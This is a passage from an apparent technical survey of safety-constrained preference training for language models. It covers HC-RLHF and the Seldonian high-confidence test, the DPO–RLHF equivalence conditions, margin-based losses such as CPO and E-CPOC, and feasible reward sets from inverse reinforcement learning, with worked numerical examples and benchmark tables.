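Their first theorem keeps the preference data fixed, but its algorithm is not offline in either sense. After every round, the current policy generates responses, and several people label each one safe or unsafe. The theorem bounds the loss in the objective and the violation of the constraint by a sum of errors. One part falls as $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of rounds, and two more fall with more labelled responses and more raters per response. The rest depends on how well the fixed comparisons cover the responses of both the ideal policy and the policies from all $K$ rounds. If that coverage is poor, the bound stays large however long the algorithm runs. The theorem also applies to a policy drawn at random from the $K$ rounds, not to the last one. Li and colleagues set out to remove this limitation.

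A second theorem removes the coverage term for an algorithm that collects new comparisons in each round. Each comparison is between a response from the current policy and one from a fixed baseline policy, and a bonus in the loss favors responses that the data cover poorly. If the baseline policy satisfies a technical condition, both errors approach zero with enough rounds and labels, whatever the original data contained. The bound depends on the number of possible prompt–response pairs instead of coverage, because the analysis assumes that a separate score is learned for each pair, with no generalization to similar pairs. For a language model, that number is so large that the theorem establishes convergence in principle but gives no usable numerical bound.

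The experiments did not test the version that collects new comparisons. Du and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF, either fixing the multiplier at a value between 1 and 4 or updating it with an existing cost model instead of human labels. They report that the fixed version did better than SACPO. The two methods use the same loss, and a multiplier of 4 gives the same ratio $\beta/\lambda=0.025$ as the SACPO model they tested, so the difference must come from other training choices, such as the learning rate and batch size.

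They also report that updating the multiplier for 20 steps, which took less than an hour, improved the results considerably. Their tables do not clearly support this. At their chosen cost limit, the updated version scored −3.0 for harmlessness and −10.0 for helpfulness, while the fixed version with a multiplier of 3 scored 10.6 and 0.1 on the same dataset with the same score models.

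## Testing the trained model and refusing to return it

The certificates that Latham and Moharrami compute from comparisons require linear scores and a finite list of responses, and a language model that writes freely has neither. A developer can instead train the model by any method, measure its behaviour on prompts not used in training, and discard it unless the measurements show that it meets the requirement. The guarantee then does not depend on how well training worked, but the procedure sometimes returns no model.

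### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, set out a general framework for algorithms of this kind. The user supplies a function $g$ that measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values for unacceptable models, and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. An algorithm $a$, which turns a dataset $D$ into a model $a(D)$, must then satisfy

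$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

They call such an algorithm Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

The probability describes the algorithm rather than any one model, which either meets the limit or doesn't. If a developer drew many datasets and ran the algorithm on each, at most a share $\delta$ of the runs would return an unacceptable model. The unacceptable share of the returned models can be larger than $\delta$, because some runs return no model. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.05 and training always produces a model just over the limit, about five runs in 100 will return a model, and all five models will be unacceptable.

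To provide this guarantee, the algorithm must be able to return no model. According to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an introduction to the framework, it returns "No Solution Found" when the user asks for something impossible, such as several incompatible kinds of fairness at once, or demands high confidence from a small dataset.

Most Seldonian algorithms split the data in two. They use one part to choose a candidate model and the other to compute an upper bound on $g$ for that candidate, and they return the candidate only if the bound is at most zero. The split is necessary because training selects a model that does well on the training data, so testing it on the same data would make it seem safer than it is.

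Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, using a simulator of human metabolism. The algorithm could replace a patient's treatment policy only if the data showed with high confidence that the new one would not make low blood sugar more common. In 200 simulated trials, it needed one to five months of data to find improvements and never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, although its objective penalised low blood sugar.

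### Training to pass the test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to language models. Like Safe RLHF, its method, HC-RLHF, maximises a helpfulness reward minus a KL penalty, subject to a limit $\tau$ on the average output of a cost model $C$. HC-RLHF is therefore a constrained optimisation, but its final test checks only whether the model is feasible.

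HC-RLHF first divides the prompts into a set for training and a set for the test. A policy trained to sit exactly on the limit would usually fail, because the test requires some margin. Training therefore uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi[C]+K\,\hat{S}_\pi[C]\le\tau,\qquad K=4\,\frac{t_{B}}{\sqrt{B}}+2\,\frac{t_{n}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi[C]$ and $\hat S_\pi[C]$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost in a sample of the policy's responses, $B$ is the number of responses per training step and $n$ is the number of test prompts. The factors $t_B$ and $t_n$ come from Student's t-distribution and are about 1.3 at the tolerance of $\delta=0.1$ that Chittepu and colleagues used. They chose the coefficients 4 and 2 by experiment. The extra caution allows for the many policies that training tries out, some of which will look safe by luck.

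This margin is large. With 4,000 test prompts and 128 responses per step, the number their four processors would generate together, $K$ is about 0.50. If costs have a standard deviation of 1, the training target is a mean cost 0.50 below the limit, whereas the test requires a margin of only about 0.02.

The standard deviation also changes how strongly training penalizes cost. In ordinary Safe RLHF, each extra unit of cost lowers a response's training score by the multiplier $\lambda$. In HC-RLHF, the reduction is $\lambda\,[1+K(C-\bar C)/S]$, where $\bar C$ is the current mean and $S$ the current standard deviation. With $K=0.5$, the penalty per unit doubles when a response is two standard deviations above the mean and falls to zero when it is two below. This partly counteracts the "safety compensation" that Peng and colleagues criticised, since the policy gains little by making very safe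 responses even safer.

HC-RLHF learns from two responses per prompt, which the current policy generates and the cost model scores. It is offline only in the sense that it collects no new human labels.

### The held-out test

After training, the model answers the $n$ held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. If the scores have mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the upper bound on the true average cost is

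$$U=\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The algorithm returns the model if $U\le\tau$, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the limit is zero, the answers have a measured mean cost of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, and the developer wants 95 per cent confidence, so $t\approx1.65$. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is $-0.05+0.052=0.002$, and the algorithm rejects the model even though its measured mean cost is below the limit. With 2,000 prompts, the bound is $-0.05+0.037=-0.013$, and the model passes. Because the measured mean varies between samples of prompts, the last column of the table gives the probability that a model with a true mean cost of −0.05 passes.

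| Test prompts | Bound if the measured mean is −0.05 | Result | Chance that a model with a true mean of −0.05 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +0.024 | No Solution Found | 30% |
| 1,000 | +0.002 | No Solution Found | 47% |
| 2,000 | −0.013 | Model returned | 72% |
| 4,000 | −0.024 | Model returned | 94% |

A model exactly at the limit passes about 5 per cent of the time, however many prompts are used. More test data therefore mainly reduces how often the algorithm rejects acceptable models.

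The algorithm returns an unacceptable model only if the model's true average cost is above $\tau$ and the computed bound is at or below $\tau$. The bound is then lower than the true average, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This proof requires that the test prompts be independent of one another and not be used to choose the model. It assumes nothing else about training, so the pessimistic constraint affects how often a model passes but not whether the guarantee holds.

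### What the guarantee covers

The test checks the cost model's average output, so if the cost model gives a low score to some kind of harmful answer, more test prompts will not reveal the mistake. HC-RLHF accounts for sampling error in that average but assumes the scores are exact, whereas Latham and Moharrami's guarantee does the reverse.

Another problem is that comparisons alone do not determine the zero point of the cost. Safe RLHF sets it with extra terms in the cost model's loss, but Chittepu and colleagues leave those terms out. They still use a cost of zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe, although nothing in their data puts the boundary there.

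A developer could avoid both problems by having people label the test answers. If raters found 30 unsafe answers among 1,000, the same formula would give an upper bound of 3.9 per cent on the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence. But this labelling would require new human judgements, which HC-RLHF is designed to do without.

The guarantee, like Latham and Moharrami's, assumes a fixed mix of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts rare in training may become common, and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

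Even for a fixed mix of prompts, the t-test is exact only if the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. Rare, extreme costs can make the approximation badly wrong. Suppose that ordinary answers have an average cost of −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1, but one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 2,000. The true average is about +0.1, yet a test with 2,000 prompts has an 82 per cent chance of containing no extreme answer, in which case the model almost always passes.

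Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It does not assume a normal distribution, only known limits on the cost, but it needs many more test prompts. If all costs lie between −5 and 5, a model with a measured mean cost of −0.05 needs about 60,000 prompts to pass at 95 per cent confidence, compared with about 1,100 for the t-test.

The guarantee applies to only one attempt. A developer who gets "No Solution Found" may be tempted to retrain with other settings and repeat the test on the same prompts. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas et al., 2017), which presents an earlier version of the framework, shows that choosing among models that each pass a test at level $\delta$ can raise the probability of failure to $\delta$ times the number of models. Ten attempts at 5 per cent could therefore return an unacceptable model half the time.

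The guarantee is restored if the developer plans for ten attempts in advance, tests each at 0.5 per cent, and learns only that earlier models failed, not on which prompts. Each test then needs about two and a half times as many prompts to pass a model with the same measured mean. *CSPI-MT* (2024) gives a more refined way to test several candidates for decision problems outside language modelling. In its experiments, which included data from French job-search counselling, the method detected improvements on the existing policy more often than earlier methods did.

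### Results against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMa3.2-3B, with both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. The cost model classified fewer of HC-RLHF's responses as harmful in all three cases. The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to compare the two methods' answers. The table shows how often it chose HC-RLHF's answer, chose Safe RLHF's, or called a tie.

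| Judged on | Qwen2.5-3B: win, tie, loss (%) | LLaMa3.2-3B: win, tie, loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, on prompts from eight categories of harm | 35, 45, 20 | 28, 55, 17 |
| Helpfulness, on 100 test prompts | 57, 14, 29 | 55, 15, 30 |
| Harmlessness, on 100 test prompts | 49, 18, 33 | 46, 25, 29 |

The paper gives no figures for Qwen2-1.5B but reports a similar trend. The lead in helpfulness is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead in harmlessness is less certain, because with 100 prompts, chance could just about produce a difference of 16 or 17 points.

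Helpfulness improved most, which is odd because a stricter cost limit leaves fewer policies to choose from and so cannot raise the highest attainable reward. The improvement must come from how training went, possibly because of the optimiser. HC-RLHF used a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than the PPO that Safe RLHF was built on.

Only the experiment with Qwen2-1.5B measured the failure rate. Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on resampled training sets of 1,000 examples, with $\tau=0$ and $\delta=0.1$. Every candidate passed the test, so no run returned "No Solution Found". A large separate dataset confirmed that each candidate met the limit according to the cost model, so the failure rate was zero. If the runs had been independent, 30 successes would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 9.5 per cent, just under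 the promised 10 per cent. The evidence is weaker than that because the training sets were resampled from one dataset.

Pessimistic training produced models well within the limit, but because no candidate failed, the experiment could not show whether the test rejects models that exceed it. An experiment on LLaMa3.2-3B used stricter limits, with 72,000 training examples, 4,000 test examples and one run at each limit. HC-RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. The paper gives no failure or refusal rate for Qwen2.5-3B.

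### "No Solution Found" as an outcome

RLHF and DPO always return a model, even when they have little data or the model behaves badly. HC-RLHF can withhold a model, but this is useful only if it also returns models reasonably often. Thomas and colleagues point out that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies the Seldonian definition. A low failure rate therefore means little without the rate at which the algorithm returns models.

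*Plotting*, a UMass Amherst tutorial on the framework, reports 1,000 runs of the algorithm at each of several dataset sizes on a simple regression problem with two constraints, allowing a 10 per cent chance of violating each. The algorithm returned nothing when data were scarce. The share of runs that returned a solution rose with more data but levelled off at about 80 per cent. No more than 0.5 per cent of runs violated either constraint, so the algorithm was far more cautious than it had to be. Ordinary least squares always returned a solution but frequently violated one of the constraints.

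Part of this drawback depends on how the developer divides the data. A larger test set makes it easier for a good candidate to pass, but leaves less data for finding one. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, another tutorial, uses 40 per cent of the data to choose the candidate and 60 per cent to test it. It calls this split arbitrary and the best split an open question.

"No Solution Found" means only that one candidate did not pass. The requirement may still be feasible, because the test set may have been too small or training may have missed a feasible policy. A separating set of weights, by contrast, would show that the requirement is impossible.

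The developer also needs a fallback if the trained model is rejected. In the diabetes example, the patient keeps the existing treatment, which satisfies the constraint because the constraint is defined relative to it. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer might revert to the base model, and they count "No Solution Found" as safe in their proof. With an absolute limit on cost, however, the base model may also exceed the limit, so reverting to it is safe only if it passes a separate test.

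A developer can apply the same held-out test to a model trained with DPO or ordinary RLHF, because the proof does not depend on the training method. Training with HC-RLHF's pessimistic constraint makes a model more likely to pass. A DPO model trained without regard to the limit may fail by a wide margin, and the test does not show how to correct it.

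## Requiring each preferred response to be more probable

HC-RLHF tests an average over many prompts, so a model can pass while ranking many individual pairs in the wrong order. A developer can instead require that, for every preference pair, the model give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, by at least a stated margin. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arrived at this requirement in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* after showing that even the optimal RLHF policy can violate it.

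### The gap at the RLHF optimum

Let $G_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ be a policy's log-probability gap for a pair. It is positive when the policy favours the preferred response. Taking logarithms of the Gibbs policy and subtracting cancels the normalising constant, as in the derivation of DPO, and leaves

$$G_{\pi^*}=G_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta},\qquad \Delta r=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

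Suppose the reference gap is −3, so the reference policy is about 20 times as likely to give the rejected response. If $\Delta r=1$ and $\beta=1$, the optimum has a gap of −2 and still favours the rejected response by about seven to one. RLHF is working as intended here, because a larger change would increase the KL penalty by more than it increased the expected reward. With $\beta$ below one third, the optimum would favour the preferred response.

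### The assumption behind DPO

According to Yang and colleagues, DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if $\pi^*$ makes the preferred response more probable in every pair in the data ($G_{\pi^*}>0$), which requires $G_{\text{ref}}>-\Delta r/\beta$. In the example, RLHF stops at a gap of −2, whereas the DPO loss for the pair keeps falling as the gap rises.

However, the sign of the gap does not separate the two methods. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that raters choose the preferred response 73 per cent of the time. If many raters label the pair, the average DPO loss is lowest where $\sigma(G_\theta-G_{\text{ref}})=0.73$, which again gives a gap of −2. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that DPO's algebra holds whatever the gap's sign. Their proof that the methods diverge uses only the labels that favour $y_w$, and the same calculation would show a divergence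 even if the optimal gap were +2.

The methods do differ when labels are one-sided, which is common. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that some public datasets contain only one label for each pair. The DPO loss then has no finite minimum, because it keeps falling as every gap grows without limit. The policy that training approaches does not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$.

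In practice, early stopping, weight decay and the limits of the network prevent this, but Hu and colleagues prove that such restrictions can lead the two methods to different policies. They trained a policy over three responses with each loss, adding the same weight-decay penalty to both. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and differed more as the penalty grew stronger.

Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*. They conclude that such constraints obscure DPO's connection to RLHF, and they rederive its loss from an estimation problem with Gaussian noise and no reward maximisation. DPO may still work well, but its success in ordinary training is not evidence that it has found the RLHF optimum.

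The analysis by Yang and colleagues is most useful as a warning about stopping training early. With $\beta=1$ and a starting gap of −3, the DPO loss for the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.05 by the time the gap reaches −0.1, yet the rejected response is still more probable than the preferred one. Yang and colleagues call the region between the reference gap and zero the "undesirable solution space".

They estimate that 45.5 per cent of the pairs in their dataset violate the assumption for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. The reference gaps had a standard deviation of about 47 nats, while the reward term averaged only 0.20. That average implies a reward difference of 0.02, at which raters would choose the better response 50.5 per cent of the time, so the scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. The estimate is not very sensitive to the scale of the scores, because if the reference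 gaps are roughly normally distributed, a reward difference of 1 for every pair would still leave about 37 per cent in violation.

The gap can be negative even when the model's preferences are good. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer responses usually have lower probabilities. If each token lowers the log-probability by 0.5 nats on average, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a gap of about −50. Requiring a positive gap therefore somewhat favours short answers.

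### Two ways of adding a margin

Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO) adds a bonus of $\gamma$ times the average gap to the RLHF objective. Despite its name, this is a penalty method with a fixed weight, and it sets no limit that the policy must meet. From the first-order condition for an optimum, Yang and colleagues derive the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CPO}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(G_\theta-G_{\text{ref}})-M\big)\Big],\qquad M=\gamma\left(\frac1{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac1{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

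Subtracting $M$ adds $M/\beta$ to the gap at which a pair reaches a given loss. In the example, an $M$ of 2.5 moves the optimal gap from −2 to 0.5. A large enough $\gamma$ provably makes the optimal gap positive for every pair.

This derivation has two weaknesses, so CPO is better judged by its results. The bonus contains $-\gamma\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. The KL penalty stays finite there, so the objective has no global maximum, and the first-order condition describes at most a local one. The formula for $M$ also gives absurdly large values for real text. A 200-token response with a typical token probability of 0.6 has a total probability of about $10^{-44}$, which makes $M$ around $10^{43}$ at $\gamma=0.25$. The paper also presents a version with the same margin for every pair as the most practical form.

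The second method, E-CPOC (Conservative Explicitly Constrained Preference Optimization), starts from a real constraint. It maximises the RLHF objective subject to $G_\pi\ge m$ for every pair, where $m>0$ is the minimum margin. This is still constrained optimisation, but the constraints alone form a feasibility problem. Each constraint is equivalent to

$$\pi(y_w\mid x)-e^{m}\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\ge0,$$

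which is linear in the policy's probabilities. The feasible policies therefore form a convex set, as they did for thresholds on average scores.

For a single pair, the solution has a gap of $\max(G_{\text{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta,\ m)$, where the first term is the gap at the RLHF optimum. If that gap is already at least $m$, it stays the same. Otherwise, it rises to exactly $m$. With $m=0.5$, the example's gap rises from −2 to 0.5.

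Calculating the correction requires $\Delta r$, and E-CPOC is meant to work without a reward model. It therefore assumes the worst case, in which the preferred response is barely better and $\Delta r$ is close to zero. Apart from some smoothing, its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{E-CPOC}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G_\theta-\max(G_{\text{ref}},m)\,]\big)\Big].$$

This is the DPO loss with every reference gap below $m$ replaced by $m$. With plentiful labels, its optimum in the example is $0.5+1=1.5$, which exceeds the constrained solution of 0.5. Yang and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to constrained RLHF, but they prove only that its gap is at least as large. The method needs no reward model, but its policy may move further from the reference than the constraint requires.

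Both methods are offline in both senses, because they use the recorded pairs and never sample from the policy.

### Where each loss stops pushing

Once the gap $G_\theta$ reaches $m$, the margin constraint is satisfied and the corresponding hinge loss, $\max(0,m-G_\theta)$, which has the same form as SLiC's, stops increasing the gap. DPO's logistic loss continues to increase the gap after the pair is ranked correctly, but its gradient shrinks as the gap grows. The table compares the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the gap, for a reference gap of −3, $m=0.5$ and $\beta=1$.

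| Current gap | DPO | E-CPOC | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0 |

E-CPOC corrects DPO's weak gradient at negative gaps. Even where DPO's gradient has almost vanished at a gap of zero, E-CPOC's is still more than half its maximum. But E-CPOC's loss is also logistic, so, unlike in the feasibility problem, training keeps widening the gap after a pair meets the margin. When a pair meets the margin exactly, its loss is still 0.69, the same as the DPO loss before any training.

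Yang and colleagues prove that their losses, divided by $\beta$, approach a hinge as $\beta$ goes to infinity. At practical values of $\beta$, the losses are far from a hinge. At $\beta=0.1$, the gap must exceed the margin by about 29 nats before the push falls to 0.05. With one label per pair, E-CPOC's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as DPO's does. The margin determines which pairs receive most of the training before training stops, but not how large their gaps finally are.

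Identity preference optimization (IPO), an earlier variant of DPO, does have a definite target. Hu and colleagues write its loss as the squared difference between $G_\theta-G_{\text{ref}}$ and $1/(2\beta)$, so the loss also penalizes a gap that rises too far. Because the target is relative to the reference, the policy can reach it and still favour the rejected response, as in the example, where the target for $G_\theta$ is −2.5.

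### Benchmarks

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CPO and compared it with nine other preference methods. The preference labels came from a reward model, ArmoRM, not from people. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges each answer against one from a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. The table shows some of the results, which they measured themselves.

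| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 14.22 | 13.47 | 19.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 16.33 | 15.06 | 22.9 |
| IPO | 21.48 | 20.41 | 26.9 |
| DPO | 24.60 | 25.09 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 23.48 | 25.91 | 30.0 |
| CPO | 25.15 | 26.57 | 32.6 |

CPO came first on every measure, but its leads on AlpacaEval 2 were small. It beat DPO by 0.55 points on the raw win rate, and it beat SimPO, which uses no reference policy, by 0.66 points on the length-controlled rate. The benchmark has only 805 prompts, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, CPO's 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 30.7 to 35.0, which is above DPO's upper limit of 30.4 but overlaps with SimPO's interval, which ends at 32.3. SLiC-HF's hinge loss gives training a definite end point, but the method came near the bottom,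 so having an end point does not guarantee good results.

In a more direct test of the theory, the reference policies were deliberately made worse by fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data. The model was then trained with DPO or CPO on the rest, and a newer judge, GPT-4.1, scored its answers.

| Share of data used to worsen the reference | Pairs violating the assumption (%) | DPO, length-controlled (%) | CPO, length-controlled (%) |
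|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9 | 17.23 | 27.60 |
| 30% | 56.8 | 15.48 | 27.35 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 15.98 | 24.34 |

The advantage of 8 to 12 points is much larger than with the ordinary reference. Under both methods, the share of pairs in the undesirable region rose early in training. It then fell quickly under CPO, but many pairs stayed there under DPO. This supports the explanation that DPO pushes too weakly on pairs that start far below zero. CPO itself scored lower with the worse references than the 33.97 per cent it reached with the ordinary one under the same judge. The paper gives no such figure for DPO, so it is unclear how much of the difference the worse references caused.

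CPO's results also depended on $\gamma$. The length-controlled win rate was about 26 per cent when $\gamma$ was 0.10 or 0.15, and between 31 and 34 per cent when it was from 0.20 to 0.40. The best value on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.25, which was also used for the main results on that benchmark.

Yang and colleagues list not testing E-CPOC as a limitation, but one of their baselines is very close to it. It replaces negative reference gaps with zero and then applies the DPO loss, which is E-CPOC with no smoothing and a margin of zero. Its length-controlled win rate was 23.86 per cent, ten points below CPO's. A positive margin might do better, but this result gives no reason to assume that E-CPOC's stronger theory leads to a better model.

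### Cycles, contradictions and slack

Margins on individual pairs can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose raters prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. For any policy, the three gaps are

$$\big[\log\pi(a)-\log\pi(b)\big]+\big[\log\pi(b)-\log\pi(c)\big]+\big[\log\pi(c)-\log\pi(a)\big]=0 .$$

If each gap were at least $m$, their sum would be at least $3m$, which is positive. So no policy satisfies all three constraints, however small the margin. The sum is a certificate of infeasibility, like the separating weights for conflicting thresholds. A developer can check it without a model.

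The same reasoning gives a complete test of feasibility when the policy can be any distribution. Each preference can be drawn as an arrow from the preferred response to the rejected one. If the arrows for a prompt form a cycle, no positive margin is feasible. If they don't, the responses can be ordered so that every arrow points forward, and probabilities that fall by a factor of at least $e^m$ at each step satisfy every constraint. A dataset with one pair per prompt has no cycles, so its constraints are always feasible in this sense, although a real network may not be able to meet every margin at once.

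The shortest cycle is a pair of contradictory labels. If one rater prefers $a$ to $b$ and another prefers $b$ to $a$, the same gap would have to be both at least $m$ and at most $-m$. Such disagreement is fairly common. When raters choose one response 73 per cent of the time, two raters disagree 39 per cent of the time.

A logistic loss does not identify such conflicts. If the reference policy gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal probabilities, E-CPOC's updates for the preferences in the cycle cancel out, so it returns the reference policy unchanged. Its loss stays high, but a high loss can also mean that training is incomplete.

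The usual remedy is to add slack to each constraint, which becomes $G_\pi\ge m-\xi_i$, where $\xi_i\ge0$ is the amount by which the policy may miss the margin. Training then minimises the total slack, which can't be less than $3m$ in the three-way cycle. A developer can use the slack for each pair to find where the policy misses its margins and examine those labels.

Minimising total slack ignores the size of the majority, though. If seven raters prefer $a$ to $b$ and three prefer $b$ to $a$, the total is smallest when the gap in favour of $a$ is exactly $m$, and the same is true for a nine-to-one split. The Bradley–Terry model would estimate a score difference of 0.85 for the first split and 2.20 for the second. Margins are therefore enough for a developer who only wants the majority's choice to win, but one who cares how strongly people prefer it would do better with a likelihood.

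### When both responses become improbable

A margin depends only on the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's. If the preferred response falls from 0.30 to 0.03 and the rejected one from 0.30 to 0.01, the gap in log probability rises from 0 to 1.10, which satisfies any margin up to 1.10. But the policy now gives some other response 96 per cent of the time, and the margin does not constrain responses outside the data.

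The RLHF objective in the original E-CPOC problem would discourage such a policy, but the loss contains only the gap. DPO has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Adam Fisch and colleagues, which found that DPO often produces policies that give almost no probability even to preferred responses.

Hu and colleagues propose a loss, TYPO, that addresses this problem. It removes the reference gap from the logistic term, leaving $-\log\sigma(G_\theta)$, and adds a multiple of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The KL term can be estimated with samples from the reference policy and needs none from the policy being trained. It rises steeply if the new policy gives very little probability to responses that the reference policy often produces. This protects typical responses outside the preference data, but the term doesn't measure whether people would like them.

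### A feasible set built from safety labels

Other judgements can also define constraints on individual examples. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses safety labels in this way. Its method, PreSa, is for continuous control, such as steering simulated robots and cars, and the paper does not test it on language models. People compare pairs of recorded movement segments by how well the agent performs the task, and they label each segment safe or unsafe.

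PreSa scores a segment by how much more probable its actions are under the new policy than under the reference, using a weighted sum of log-probability ratios. Let $s_i$ be the score of segment $i$, $\bar s$ the average score, and $y_i$ its label, which is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. The feasible set contains every policy for which

$$\sigma\big(y_i\,(s_i-\bar s)\big)\ \ge\ q\qquad\text{for every segment } i .$$

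At $q=0.95$, each safe segment must score at least 2.94 above the average and each unsafe one at least 2.94 below it. Finding such a policy would be a pure feasibility problem. Gong and colleagues solve an easier problem. They minimise a preference loss and require the left-hand side to reach $q$ only on average, alternating between updates to the policy and the multiplier on the fixed data. Because the left-hand side never exceeds 1, very good segments can offset bad ones only to a limited extent. If the unweighted average is 0.95, at most a tenth of the segments can be on the wrong side of $\bar s$.

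The tests of PreSa mainly used artificial labels calculated from known rewards and costs. The trained policy stayed within the cost limit on 14 of the 17 tasks with detailed results. In a smaller driving experiment with human labels, evaluators judged 85 per cent of PreSa's behaviour safe, compared with 63 per cent for a version of Safe RLHF.

The three failures are possible because the constraint applies to recorded segments, while the cost depends on what the new policy does. Gong and colleagues prove that a policy's average value for the left-hand side generalizes to new segments, but only to segments from the same source as the dataset. In a simulated drone task with a cost limit of 1, raising $q$ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72. At $q=0.85$, it was still 1.13.

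## Finding every reward function consistent with the judgements

A developer can also put the constraints on the reward instead of the policy. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) finds the feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions that agree with a fixed set of human judgements. Defining this set requires no objective, so this is a purer feasibility problem than the policy-based methods. To obtain a policy, the developer must then choose one reward from the set and maximise it, or find a policy that does well under every reward in the set.

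The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Kim and colleagues estimate such a set from recorded data and add pairwise comparisons to it.

### Demonstrations as linear constraints

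A Markov decision process describes an agent that is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The first state comes from a distribution $\mu_0$, and a discount factor $\gamma<1$ makes later rewards count for less. Let $d(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. These shares sum to one, and the policy's average reward is $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$, or $r\cdot d$ for short. Finding the best policy is then a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

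$$\max_{d\ge0}\ r\cdot d\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a d(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

The constraint says that the time spent in a state must equal the time that flows into it. Every linear programme has a dual, which here assigns a value $v(s)$ to each state:

$$\min_v\ (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0\cdot v\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ \text{ for every } s,a.$$

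Multiplying each inequality by $d(s,a)$ and adding them up shows that $(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0\cdot v$ is at least $r\cdot d$ for every policy. The smallest such bound equals the reward of the best policy. A demonstrator with shares $d_e$ is therefore within $\epsilon_g$ of optimal exactly when some $v$ satisfies the inequalities and

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0\cdot v-r\cdot d_e\le\epsilon_g .$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning we know $r$ and solve for $d$, whereas here we know $d_e$ and solve for $r$ and $v$. All the conditions are linear in $r$ and $v$, so the solutions form a convex set with flat sides.

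If the state is a prompt and the action is a complete response, $\gamma$ can be zero, and $v$ is at least the score of the best response. Suppose a demonstrator answers a prompt with B 90% of the time, A 10% of the time, and never C. With $\epsilon_g=0.1$, no response can score more than 0.11 above B. With $\epsilon_g=0$, A and B must tie for the highest score, even if the demonstrator chose A by mistake, because an optimal policy mixes only responses that are tied.

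### Comparisons as linear constraints

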